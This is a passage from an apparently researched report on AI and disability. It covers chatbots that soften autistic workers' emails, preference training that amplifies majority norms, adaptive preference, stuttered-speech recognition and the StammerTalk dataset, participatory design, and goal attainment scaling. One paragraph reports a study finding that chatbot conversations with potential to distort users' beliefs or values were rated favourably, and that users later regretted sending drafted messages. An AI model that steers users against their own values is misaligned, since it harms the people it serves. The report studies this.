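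Gupta and Buryi count encouragement to mask as harm. They had no neurodivergent people judge the answers, and they acknowledge that they can't say which ones users would prefer. So their score is also a norm set by its designers, though this one opposes normalisation. The translation system might serve the worker better if all they want is for the boss to stop complaining. But it would not answer the question of someone who has thought about it and wants to seem more normal in Tuesday's meeting.

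### How majority ratings can set the default style

A chatbot's default style comes partly from people's ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which developers collect people's choices between responses, train a preference model to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

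Suppose raters choose between a softened email and a direct one. Non-autistic people make up 95% of the raters and choose the softened email 80% of the time. The other 5% are autistic and choose the direct one 80% of the time. Overall, the softened email wins 77% of the comparisons. A standard preference model gives the two emails scores r₁ and r₂ so that

P(softened over direct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

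A win rate of 77% corresponds to a score difference of about 1.21. Without autistic raters, the difference would be 1.39, so including them changes the scores only a little.

The next step exaggerates the majority's preference. Developers usually train the chatbot to get high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal result of this training,

new odds of softening = old odds × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

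where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot was equally likely to write either email at first, and β is 0.2, it will soften about 99.8% of emails. Nearly a quarter of the ratings favoured the direct email, but the chatbot would almost never write one unless someone asked.

If raters saw what the user wanted and judged the emails accordingly, they would choose the direct email whenever the user preferred directness. Besides ratings, the default comes from the written principles and other training material developers use, and from the large amount of polite office prose a model learns from before anyone rates its answers.

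Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, argue that preference training makes majority norms the standard for acceptable language. They had models rewrite Reddit sentences in the voices of an autistic and a non-autistic person. Across 13,274 pairs, the autistic versions kept slightly less of the original wording than the non-autistic versions (a difference of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1) and preserved the meaning equally well. One model produced a heading with nothing under it when asked for the autistic voice. The models were fairly small, and the researchers did not compare any model before and after preference training, so their results are weak evidence about the effects of that training.

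### Coaching the non-autistic person instead

The double empathy problem holds that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. If so, a chatbot could coach the non-autistic person, though its advice may reflect the underlying model's assumptions. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate group work. The simulations made the non-autistic characters responsible for accommodating the autistic one, but also portrayed the autistic character as struggling and socially dependent.

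Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBridge*, tried to avoid such stereotypes by leaving autism out of their instructions to the model. They gave it examples of direct, literal conversation instead. A non-autistic user chats with the resulting character about a topic of the user's choice:

1. The user types a message.
2. The software offers three versions of it, two of which the character could misunderstand.
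3. The user sends one, and the character answers it or asks what the user meant.
4. The software explains how the message could come across and, if necessary, suggests a clearer one.

For example, "Is there a way to speed up a vision model?" could be a yes-or-no question, while "What methods can be used?" is clearly a request for methods. The other exercises cover figures of speech, ambiguous emojis, and direct remarks that people take as rude. Three autistic students reviewed the design at three stages. They said they would ask which meaning the user intended rather than guess, and recommended that the character do the same.

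Twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34 did each exercise twice. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 5.83 with the statement that the simulation helped them recognise differences in communication style, and 6.42 with the statement that autism is a social difference others need to understand. They also tended to agree (5.33) that social skills training can benefit autistic people, but they could believe this and still think non-autistic people have something to learn. Haroon and colleagues did not compare participants' views before and after the exercises or observe them with a real autistic person, so it isn't clear whether anyone would read a colleague's email differently afterwards.

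The simulation also reinforced some stereotypes. One participant thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors literally. Another felt that the feedback took agency away from the user and catered to the character's "whims".

Five participants did not find the character's messages blunt, though they were meant to be, and some called them neutral or factual. The model may be bad at bluntness, perhaps because its training rewards tact. Or directness may offend people less than many autistic workers fear, in which case some masking is unnecessary. But these participants knew the study was about autistic communication, and a manager reading an email after a bad day might be less generous.

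An autistic worker can't make her manager use NeuroBridge, but she can open a chatbot on her own phone. This may be one reason people use AI mostly to change the autistic side of the conversation, even if they think the other side should change too.

### What masking costs

In 2017 Laura Hull and colleagues asked 92 autistic adults about masking. Many said they were exhausted afterwards and felt they were not being themselves. In 2018 Sarah Cassidy and colleagues found that autistic adults who masked more also reported more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, even after the researchers allowed for depression, anxiety and employment. In a 2019 survey of 262 autistic adults by Eilidh Cage and Zoe Troxell-Whitman, people who masked heavily in some settings and little in others reported more stress than people who masked little everywhere. Someone who masks only at work might well be in the more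 stressed group.

These studies show that masking and distress are correlated, but a hostile workplace could cause both. Research that Gupta and Buryi cite describes masking as a response to stigma rather than a free choice. If so, a worker who stopped masking while the stigma remained might be no better off.

The three studies also predate ChatGPT. Their participants had to watch their own faces, voices and words during a conversation. A chatbot takes over much of that effort when people write messages, so it may reduce the exhaustion but not the feeling of being someone else. Ma and colleagues suspect that people who rely on a chatbot will lose the ability to write such messages alone, though they did not measure this. Coworkers who know someone only through polished emails may also be more surprised by how that person talks in a meeting.

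These chatbots may also reduce users' privacy. Curry, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers*, interviewed 11 relatives and support professionals about workers who were autistic or had intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD). The interviewees proposed tools that would explain unclear feedback or give discreet reminders during a conversation. Curry and colleagues warn that such tools could expose workers to employer surveillance. For example, if a company supplies the chatbot and keeps the drafts, a manager could read what the worker was trying to hide.

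### An employee who masks to keep her job

Suppose an autistic accounts clerk lost her last job after complaints that her emails were rude. This is a realistic worry. Curry and colleagues cite a study in which close to a third of 315 autistic adults said an employer had dismissed them at some point. In her new job, she runs every email through a chatbot, and she says that this is what she wants. She has reason to continue if

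(p₀ − p₁) × J > M

where p₀ is her chance of losing the job this year if she writes in her own way, p₁ is her chance of losing it with the chatbot, J is the harm of losing it, and M is the harm of a year's masking. If the chatbot reduces the risk from 30% to 10%, and losing the job would be a harm of 100 points, masking is worth up to 20 points to her. If it costs her 12, she should carry on. If her manager learned to read direct emails without taking offence, and p₀ fell to 15%, masking would be worth only 5 points and she should stop.

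Philosophers would ask whether her wish is an adaptive preference, one that a person forms because her options are restricted and that may therefore be a poor guide to what is good for her. Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster thought the fox's lack of interest can't justify keeping the grapes from him, since he lost interest only because he couldn't have them.

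If the clerk says, "I'd rather write in my own way, but I need this job," she has made a reasonable decision and, unlike the fox, still wants what she gave up. She is more like the fox if she comes to say that her own way of writing was never worth keeping, because using it would put her job at risk. M in the formula has then fallen to zero, so masking seems to have no downside. Ma and colleagues describe something close to this in users who came to think their own voices inadequate.

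She might also have discovered that she likes writing tactfully, much as newcomers to exoskeletons came to want more assistance. Elster distinguished such learning from adaptation partly by whether the preference reverses once the lost options are available again. Her dislike of her direct style was probably adaptive if she went back to it when her manager stopped minding. If she kept softening her emails, she had probably learned that she likes tact, though habit could have the same effect.

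In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue against judging social arrangements by how satisfied people are with them. She described severely malnourished women in India who had not thought of themselves as malnourished until they learned it from a government programme. Nussbaum proposed judging a society by a list of capabilities that everyone should have, including free expression, the social basis for self-respect and the ability to seek work on equal terms with others.

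On this view, a company that dismissed people for being direct would be wrong to do so even if a survey showed that autistic employees were happy with their chatbots. But the list doesn't settle what the clerk should do this year, because it includes both work and self-expression, and masking protects her job while limiting her self-expression. Nussbaum's argument is mainly a reason to change the company, and taking away the chatbot first would leave the clerk worse off.

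In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes objects to how easily people use the idea against disabled people. When disabled people say they are content to be disabled, critics reply that these people have merely adapted to a bad situation. That reply works only if we already know that being disabled is bad, which is the point in dispute. By the same reasoning, a hostile majority could dismiss gay people who say they are glad to be gay.

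A critic who says that no self-respecting autistic person would want to mask makes a similar mistake about the clerk, treating what she wants as proof that something is wrong with how she came to want it. If she had refused to mask, someone else could have said that she had merely got used to being isolated. Barnes's argument implies that we should take the clerk seriously when she says that the rewritten emails are not much of a burden. She could still be wrong, and the pressure on her is real, since she has already lost one job.

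Serene Khader offers a more practical test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She is suspicious of a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up after reflection and under better conditions. She warns against confusing such preferences with sensible trade-offs by people who have only bad options. When a preference looks suspicious, she recommends talking with the person about it and about other possibilities, rather than overruling them.

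The clerk's wish formed under bad conditions, and she might well give it up under better ones. But if she softens only her work emails and writes to her friends as she pleases, the wish hardly conflicts with her basic flourishing. The person who could no longer send any email without ChatGPT is more worrying. Khader's test is the most useful of the four approaches here because it separates these two cases without requiring us to condemn all masking or accept every request for it. A chatbot could help by asking the clerk once whether she wants all her messages softened or only those to her manager, and whether she would like help asking the manager for clearer feedback. If she says she only wants the email, the chatbot should write it.

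Her approval of each email would not settle the matter. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who sent messages the chatbot had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

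The study was not about autistic people, and Sharma and colleagues do not consider delegating a task harmful in itself. Under their definition, an email that says what the clerk means in a tone she has chosen would not count as disempowering. They also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to the chatbot. Still, a thumbs-up given as soon as the email appears can't reflect later regret, so a developer who trained a chatbot on these ratings could end up encouraging what users regret.

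A better check would be to show the clerk some of her sent emails a few weeks later and ask which she would send again. She might stand by every message to her manager but regret the one the chatbot wrote to a colleague whose father had died.

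## Speech recognition for people who stutter: participatory design of data and measures

People who stutter usually can't choose how speech recognition software writes down their words, whereas an autistic worker with a chatbot can decide, email by email, whether to soften hers. About 1% of people stutter, meaning they involuntarily repeat sounds or words, stretch sounds out, or get stuck for a moment (a block). Software for captions, dictation and voice assistants makes many more mistakes with their speech than with fluent speech. Before developers can count the mistakes, somebody has to decide whether a correct transcript includes the stuttering. A community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter made that decision themselves when they built a dataset of their own speech.

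### Word error rate

Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate. A person first writes a reference transcript of a recording. Developers then line up the software's transcript with the reference and count the words that the software replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the reference. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the software adds a lot of words.

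The reference can follow either of two conventions. A verbatim transcript keeps repeated words, partial words and fillers such as "um". An intended-speech transcript, which some researchers call semantic, keeps only what the speaker meant to say. *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) gives the example "when when are you guys getting", which becomes "when are you guys getting" as intended speech. The table scores four possible transcripts of it, two of which wrongly have "eating" instead of "getting".

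| Software's transcript | Error rate, verbatim reference (6 words) | Error rate, intended-speech reference (5 words) |
|---|---|---|
| when when are you guys getting | 0% | 20% (1 insertion) |
| when are you guys getting | 17% (1 deletion) | 0% |
| when when are you guys eating | 17% (1 substitution) | 40% (1 insertion, 1 substitution) |
| when are you guys eating | 33% (1 deletion, 1 substitution) | 20% (1 substitution) |

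The verbatim reference counts the second "when" as speech, so software makes a mistake by leaving it out, whereas under the intended-speech reference the mistake is writing it down. Either mistake counts as much as transcribing "getting" as "eating", which would confuse a reader far more.

Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, tested two versions of Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, on 2,621 three-second podcast clips. On fluent clips, both versions had an error rate of about 23%, which is high partly because such short clips give the software little context. The rates on stuttered clips were much higher:

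| Version of Whisper | Verbatim reference | Intended-speech reference |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2022 | 43.5% | 48.9% |
| Released in 2023 | 41.4% | 42.0% |

The newer version improved much more at transcribing intended speech than at transcribing speech verbatim, and it became worse at writing down repeated words. When a speaker repeated the first sound of "just", the older version wrote "j-j-j-j-j-just" and the newer one wrote "just". A developer who used only intended-speech references would have seen only improvement. Sridhar and Wu consider the change partly a loss because some people who stutter want a transcript to show how they speak.

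Whisper also sometimes outputs text that nobody spoke. The older version did this in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones, and the newer version in 2.9% and 0.9%. When one speaker stuttered on the word "earth", Whisper produced "oink oink oink oink oink oink". A word error rate counts this the same as any other six wrong words. Sridhar and Wu added degrading noises to an existing list of harms from such text.

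### Whether to remove the stutter

*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech. About 59% of those on speech recognition aimed to transcribe intended speech, meaning the speaker's words without the stuttering, often without acknowledging that this was a choice. Toyin and colleagues also surveyed 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The pathologists preferred verbatim transcripts, which help them assess patients, while people who stutter favoured intended speech for help with communication. Transcribing intended speech therefore suits many people who stutter, though few of the researchers had asked them.

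Some systems go further and turn stuttered speech into fluent speech. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STEAMROLLER*, describe one that works in three steps:

1. A speech recogniser transcribes what the person says.
2. Several copies of a language model propose corrections, and another copy either accepts one or sends them back with comments.
3. A voice-cloning model reads the corrected text aloud in an imitation of the speaker's voice.

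"I never lost a pa- pa- passenger" becomes "I never lost a passenger". A short exchange takes about three seconds to process.

Xu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who stutter before designing the system. Two thirds said that stuttering made it harder for listeners to understand them, especially at work, and two thirds wanted instant correction for occasions such as presentations, phone calls and interviews. The speakers who wanted correction chose fluent output as a goal themselves, but it also serves listeners, whose impatience may be one reason the speakers want it.

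The system reduced the word error rate on one set of recordings from 21.5% to 15.4%, measured against reference transcripts that leave out the stuttering. People who stutter gave it 66.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, close to the usual average of 68. The remaining errors matter more than they would in captions, because the listener hears words the speaker never said in what sounds like the speaker's own voice.

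In the International Stuttering Association's *Declaration of the Right to Stutter*, by contrast, organisations of people who stutter accept that individuals may want to speak differently, but as a community they reject the expectation that everyone should stop stuttering. "It is our right to speak as we do," they write. Someone could sign this declaration and still use a fluency program to phone the bank. An employer who expected staff to use the program on every call would be going against the declaration.

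The same person may also want different transcripts in different situations. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, asked four people who stutter how they would like software to represent their speech. They cared most about getting the content across when they gave voice commands, dictated texts or talked to family and friends. They saw value in a verbatim record when they talked to people who knew little about stuttering. One woman recalled a job interview in which her stuttering was mistaken for incompetence, and would have liked an accurate transcript as evidence. A man thought captions marking a stutter would help listeners know when he was moving on to the next word.

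One set of annotations can produce transcripts with or without the stutter. In the notation that Tang and colleagues use, a stuttered "prepare" is "[pr-pr-pr-]/sprepare", where "/s" marks a repeated sound. Deleting the marker, the brackets and the text inside them gives "prepare", while deleting only the marker and the brackets gives "pr-pr-pr-prepare". Developers with such data can let users choose, but still need to set a default.

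### How StammerTalk built its dataset

StammerTalk began in 2020 as a podcast by and for Chinese-speaking people who stutter, and grew into an online community with hundreds of members. *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu, 2024) describes how the group came to collect speech data. Its leaders had the idea in December 2022, during an online conversation with one of the two researchers. Rong Gong, a co-founder who works for a speech technology company, volunteered to run the project. He and Lezhi Wang, a data scientist, recorded 70 other people who stutter by video call during 2023.

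Each session included half an hour of conversation, mostly about the participant's life and experience of stuttering, and half an hour of reading 200 voice commands aloud. Many participants had rarely talked with another person who stutters, and enjoyed doing so. Interviewers could ask people who read too fluently to stutter on purpose or repeat the list, so some of the stuttering in the commands was deliberate.

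A commercial company, rather than members of StammerTalk, did most of the transcription, working for free and using annotators who do not stutter. Gong wrote their guidelines with advice from clinicians, researchers and other people who stutter, trained the annotators over three trial rounds, and checked all the transcripts himself.

The community chose verbatim transcripts, with markers for repeated words, repeated sounds, blocks, stretched sounds and fillers. A natural "um" that didn't disrupt the flow of speech did not count as stuttering. Members thought verbatim transcripts were more accurate and would affirm that stuttering has a place in human speech. LibriStutter, an earlier English dataset, instead used audiobooks read by fluent people, with artificial stutters inserted and each one transcribed as "STUTTER".

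The finished dataset contains 48.8 hours of speech from 72 people, including the two interviewers, with more than 28,000 marked stuttering events (Gong, Xue and colleagues, 2024, *AS-70*). Li and Wu used the recordings to test Whisper in *Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering* (2024), counting errors by character, as is usual for Chinese. The table gives their results for people with severe stuttering, meaning those who stuttered on more than a fifth of what they said.

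| Task and reference | Total error rate | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, intended speech | 19.5% | 4.9% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Conversation, verbatim | 31.3% | 5.2% | 24.2% | 1.8% |
| Voice commands, intended speech | 66.5% | 21.3% | 1.5% | 43.6% |
| Voice commands, verbatim | 59.3% | 21.1% | 14.4% | 23.7% |

For each task, Li and Wu scored the same Whisper output against two references, a verbatim transcript and a transcript of the intended speech. In conversation, Whisper often dropped repeated words, which counts as an error only against the verbatim reference. With voice commands, it added so much text that the intended-speech reference gave the worse score, though some of that text was probably repetition that the speaker had actually produced. Li and Wu suspect that Whisper performs poorly on short commands because they provide little context.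 The results for severe stuttering come from only seven people in conversation and four with commands. For mild stuttering in conversation, the choice of reference changed the error rate only from 10.7% to 12.5%.

Li and Wu think Whisper's tendency to smooth out repetitions may reveal a bias against stuttering. But the survey by Toyin and colleagues suggests that many people who stutter would welcome smoothing in everyday communication. A more convincing objection is that Whisper smooths everyone's speech, including that of people who would rather have their repetitions transcribed.

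Other researchers soon had access to the recordings, and *Findings of the 2024 Mandarin Stuttering Event Detection and Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) describes a competition that used them. Gong and colleagues found that further training on the dataset improved Whisper's recognition of stuttered speech. But for their own benchmark, they removed the stuttering from the reference transcripts, even though Gong had led the project that insisted on verbatim ones. A community can evidently want both a full record of its speech and software that gets the message right.

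*Our Collective Voices*, published in 2025, credits the dataset with promoting self-advocacy and structural change for people who stutter in China. Contributors reported gains in confidence and friendship, but much of the research on the project comes from people who helped run it or worked closely with those who did. No independent researcher has measured its wider social effects.

Researchers have also been training software on artificial stuttering for several years. Sridhar and Wu mention Stutter-TTS, a speech generator from 2022 whose output reduced a recogniser's word error rate on stuttered speech by a relative 5.7%. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026) describes newer generators that can add five kinds of stuttering to a Mandarin sentence. These generators learn from whole recordings of people who stutter, including sentences without stuttering, because pace and other vocal qualities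 can differ there too. Artificial data could spare volunteers many hours of recording, but it could also give developers less reason to talk to people who stutter.

### Degrees and stages of participation

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted workers to have a say in the computer systems that employers were introducing. The Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, and in the 1980s Swedish and Danish print workers helped design newspaper layout tools in the Utopia project. These projects aimed to give workers more power as well as better software.

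Participatory projects vary widely in how much power they give participants. Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969), devised for American city planning, is still a common way to describe this range. On the lowest rungs, officials only pretend to involve people. On the middle rungs, they inform or consult people but can ignore what they hear. On the top rungs, citizens share decisions as partners, hold a majority or a veto, or run the programme themselves.

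Apple consulted people who stutter when it surveyed 61 of them about voice assistants in 2022. It also tested three technical changes, including one to how the software detects the end of speech, so that it would interrupt fewer people in the middle of a block. This work was useful, but answering a survey doesn't give people a say in what the company does next. StammerTalk's members ran their own project, which puts them near the top of the ladder of participation, at least for the data.

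Users can take part at several stages, and may have a lot of power at one and none at another.

| Stage | What users can help decide | What happened with the StammerTalk dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | What the technology should do | Members chose to improve the recognition of stuttered Chinese |
| Data | Whom to record and how to transcribe them | Members recorded one another, set the conventions and checked the transcripts |
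| Measure | What counts as an error | Li and Wu scored software against both references, while Gong and colleagues used intended speech |
| Release | Who may use the data, and for what | Members wanted to share the data openly and had to work through the laws of several countries |

Later, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people who stutter in China and the United States how they wanted such data governed, which let people other than the project's leaders take part at the release stage.

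Most research involves users only at the data stage, if at all. Fewer than 20% of the papers that Toyin and colleagues reviewed reported working with people who stutter or clinicians. In 24 papers, these people helped to collect or label data; in seven, they helped to evaluate a system; and in two, they gave interviews or took part in a user study. By the time someone is labelling recordings, other people have usually decided what the system is for.

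### Ten years with a feeding robot

The feeding robot that a quadriplegic man tried at home for five days came out of a project already a decade old. In *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024) look back on that project and two others in robotics. About half of user studies in their field include nobody with the disability the robot is for. They say this is partly because recruiting and transporting participants takes more time than research schedules allow.

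All three teams worked closely with one or two disabled people for long periods and brought in larger groups for particular studies. Over time, the teams learned things they would have missed in a single session. For example, the strength of a person's voice can change from day to day, which affects how well speech technology works for them. Long-term partners also got past the novelty of the robot, so their opinions were a better guide to everyday use.

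In one project, the user helped choose the robot's tasks as well as test it. He wanted to play with his granddaughter, who had barely acknowledged him. The researchers adapted a mobile robot so that he could play indoor basketball with her, and after three sessions they had developed a relationship. An engineer who started from a list of daily living tasks would probably have worked on feeding or dressing instead.

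The researchers also tried to help in ways unrelated to robots. They wrote a program to manage one partner's mailing list and helped him find resources for appealing a health insurer's refusal. He said being an author on their paper had strengthened his grant applications. StammerTalk had more formal control over its project than these men had over theirs, but a robotics laboratory can offer equipment and engineers that a volunteer community could not afford.

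### Abandoned devices and the evidence for participation

A 1993 survey by Betsy Phillips and Hongxin Zhao is the classic evidence for listening to users. The 227 disabled adults they surveyed in the United States had completely abandoned 29.3% of their assistive devices. They were more likely to abandon a device when nobody had considered their opinion in choosing it, when it was easy to obtain, when it performed badly, and when their needs or priorities had changed.

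Stefano Federici and Simone Borsci (2016) interviewed 558 people who had received devices from four Italian centres and found that 19% had abandoned theirs. The rate ranged from about 13% to 24% between centres and was related to how staff provided devices and followed up.

A device that works well in a clinic can also fail at home, for reasons that a trial in a hospital corridor would miss. Rautela, Swain and Vasudevan (2026), in *Participatory Design for Assistive Mobility in Indian Homes, Grounded in Lived Experience*, worked with 22 people with leg impairments. Of six they interviewed at a health centre, four needed help from others indoors and described wheelchairs as mainly for use outside. Raised thresholds at bathroom and kitchen doors were a common obstacle.

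These studies are limited evidence for participatory design. Phillips and Zhao asked about choosing an existing device, not about helping to design one. People who have given up on a device may also be more likely to remember being ignored. And abandonment isn't always a failure, since some people recover or find something better.

Researchers have compared participatory with ordinary design more often for business software than for assistive technology. In 2015 Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi reviewed 87 studies of user involvement in software projects. User involvement contributed to success in 52 studies and to failure in 12, and its effect was unclear in 23. Projects that involve users may also have better managers or more money, so the results don't prove that involvement caused the success.

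Stuttering research does offer a direct comparison of labels. Trained annotators who probably did not stutter first labelled SEP-28K, the podcast collection that Sridhar and Wu used. Sridhar relabelled the 2,621 clips in the study and changed more than a quarter of them, although he had mostly picked clips on which the original annotators agreed. Tang and colleagues compared the two sets and found 288 clips in which the original annotators had marked a stretched sound where Sridhar heard none, and 35 in which the reverse happened. Many of the disputed sounds were ordinary speech, such as a long "um" from someone thinking about an answer.

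Personal experience can help distinguish a block from a stretched sound when a listener may hear a repeated or drawn-out sound in both cases. Sridhar told Tang and colleagues that a block is like a jammed door that you have to bump into again and again, whereas a stretched sound is like slowly pushing open a heavy one.

The comparison still doesn't establish that Sridhar's labels were right. He was one listener, and neither study compared software trained on each set of labels. Researchers could run that comparison and ask speakers to judge the results on recordings of themselves. If the software trained on Sridhar's labels matched the speakers' judgments more often, that would be good evidence that participation improves the product.

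### Objections to participatory design

Participation can become unpaid work. StammerTalk's two interviewers gave up much of a year, and contributors received 100 yuan (about $14) for an hour. The interviewers had career reasons for taking part, and 49 of 55 contributors who answered a survey named the meaning of the project among their most important reasons. Such motives are a good justification for little or no pay when a community controls the result, but a poor one when a company makes money from the data. AImpower, the American non-profit led by Shaomei Wu, offered £35 for a similar session in English, according to Stamma's *Company seeks stammering samples to train AI*. Nanavati and colleagues point out that payment for the session may still not cover the whole burden, because a disabled participant may have to book a carer and a suitable vehicle and rearrange meals and medication.

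The people who take part are often atypical. Of the 55 StammerTalk contributors, 48 were under 35, and 46 had already had therapy or contact with other people who stutter. Someone who avoids speaking whenever possible is unlikely to volunteer for an hour of recorded conversation. In robotics, the long-term partners were all technology enthusiasts. Atypical users are still usually a better guide than none, but Nanavati and colleagues recommend combining close work with a few people and shorter studies of many, such as one at a trade fair that reached 24 disabled people in four days.

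Members of a community also disagree. During the work on labelling guidelines, Sridhar heard a block in a recording where Wu heard only repeated sounds. Jia Bin, a clinician who stutters, advised against paying much attention to breathing, because people may change their breathing to avoid a stutter. Wu replied that trying to avoid a stutter might itself be part of stuttering, and they did not settle the question. Wu proposed that one person annotate a recording and others with relevant experience review it in turn, instead of taking a majority vote on each label. This preserves more of the reasoning, but the last reviewer may have the most influence.

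Disagreement is less of a problem when software can let each person choose, for example between verbatim captions and captions with the stuttering removed. Disagreement is harder to avoid when a decision is shared, such as whether to let a company use everyone's recordings for a fluency program that some contributors would find insulting.

The most serious objection is that consultation often changes nothing. A company can hold workshops and then release the product it had already planned. As with most robots for autistic children, developers may decide the product's purpose before they consult anyone. One safeguard is to publish what participants asked for, what the developers did about it and why. Another is to give participants a veto over specific decisions, such as the release of their data. A veto can delay or stop a useful project, but without one, participants depend on the developers'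 goodwill.

### The duty to consult disabled people

Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires states to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, including children, through their representative organisations. The duty applies when states develop and carry out laws and policies to implement the convention, and when they make other decisions on issues that concern disabled people.

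In 2018, the committee that monitors the convention said that the organisations should be ones that disabled people lead and govern themselves, not charities that other people run on their behalf. It also said that authorities should prioritise these organisations' views on issues that directly affect disabled people and explain how they took those views into account. This guidance addresses the complaint about empty consultation, but the article does not give disabled people a veto.

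The article binds the states that have joined the convention and does not directly bind companies. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. OpenAI therefore had no duty under the article to ask people who stutter how Whisper should transcribe them. But a government that has ratified the convention and wants to introduce automatic transcription in its courts should consult organisations of people who stutter, among others. They might well ask for more than one kind of transcript. A witness may not want a jury to read every repeated word as hesitation, while a defendant may want the record to show that a long silence was a block, not reluctance to answer.

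## Goal attainment scaling: a score built on each person's own goals

Disabled people who help to design a product can still want different things from it. The man who tried a feeding robot at home achieved three of his own five goals. But this count leaves out partial progress, and researchers can't easily combine it with results from people who had other goals. Goal attainment scaling (GAS) deals with both problems by scoring each person on their own goals and converting the results to a common scale.

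### How the method works

Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman developed the method at a mental health centre in Minneapolis. *Goal Attainment Scaling* (Kiresuk and Sherman, 1968) explains that giving every patient the same tests meant scoring many of them on problems they didn't have. Clinicians there objected, "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!", referring to a standard personality questionnaire. Drug researchers have had the same difficulty. *A systematic review to investigate the measurement properties of goal attainment scaling* (Gaasterland, Jansen-van der Weide and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. These trials often measured how far boys could walk in six minutes, which is irrelevant to boys who already use a wheelchair.

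The method has four steps:

1. Before treatment starts, someone chooses the person's goals. There are usually three or four, according to a practical guide by Turner Stokes, also called *Goal Attainment Scaling*.
2. For each goal, they describe a range of outcomes from −2 (the worst that seems likely) to +2 (the best), with 0 as the outcome they expect. At least two of these levels must be precise enough for a stranger to judge.
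3. They give each goal a weight for its importance, or weight all the goals equally.
4. At a date fixed in advance, someone who took no part in the treatment finds out which level the person has reached on each goal.

A formula then combines the results into one score, T:

T = 50 + 10Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

Here x is the level reached on a goal, w is the goal's weight, and Σ means the sum over all goals. If the predictions were realistic, x averages 0 across many patients, with a standard deviation of about 1. The expression under the square root is the variance of Σwx, so dividing by its square root makes scores comparable between people with different numbers of goals. The 50 sets the average score, and the 10 sets the standard deviation.

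The remaining symbol, ρ (rho), is the average correlation between a person's goals. It is 0 if success on one goal is unrelated to success on the others, and 1 if the person succeeds or fails on all of them together. Estimating a separate correlation for every pair of goals would be impractical, so Kiresuk and Sherman proposed using a single value. They suggested 0.3 for most purposes, without formal justification. A poor choice makes the scores too spread out or too bunched together, but it doesn't favour one treatment over another in a randomised trial.

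Suppose a woman with tetraplegia is about to get a robot arm. She chooses three equally important goals, none of which she can now achieve without help.

| Level | Drinks she takes by herself each afternoon | Dinners a week at which she feeds herself | Chess games a month in which she moves her own pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| +1 | 3 | 4 or 5 | 3 |
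| +2 | 4 or more | 6 or 7 | 4 or more |

Three months later she takes three drinks, feeds herself at four dinners and plays two games, which gives her +1, +1 and 0. With each weight equal to 1, Σwx is 2, and Σw and Σw² are both 3:

T = 50 + 20 / √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = 50 + 20 / √4.8 ≈ 59

If she had managed two drinks, two dinners and one game, her levels would be 0, 0 and −1, and her score would be about 45. A score below 50 means she made less progress than expected, but she would still be doing three things she couldn't do before.

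The score also depends on how the goals are weighted. If chess were three times as important to her as each of the other goals, her score would fall from 59 to 55, because chess was the goal on which she did no better than expected.

### The same ability, different scores

Suppose two men get the same robot arm and become equally good at using it. Both can now pick up a cup and drink, but neither can pour. The first man's only goal was to drink by himself, and he reaches +1. The second man's only goal was to make his own coffee, and he reaches −1. With a single goal, the formula reduces to 50 + 10x, so they score 60 and 40. The difference shows that the arm did more of what the first man wanted.

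Now suppose both men wanted to drink by themselves, and both end up taking three drinks an afternoon. The first man's therapist expected two drinks and the second man's expected four. If each drink counts as one level, the scores are again 60 and 40, but this time the arm did the same for both men and only the forecasts differed. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two cases apart.

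The number of goals also affects the score. Someone who does one level better than expected on every goal scores 60 with one goal, 64 with three and 65 with five. The score rises because the formula is based on the assumption that the goals are only loosely related, which would make doing well on several more impressive than doing well on one.

### Other individual measures

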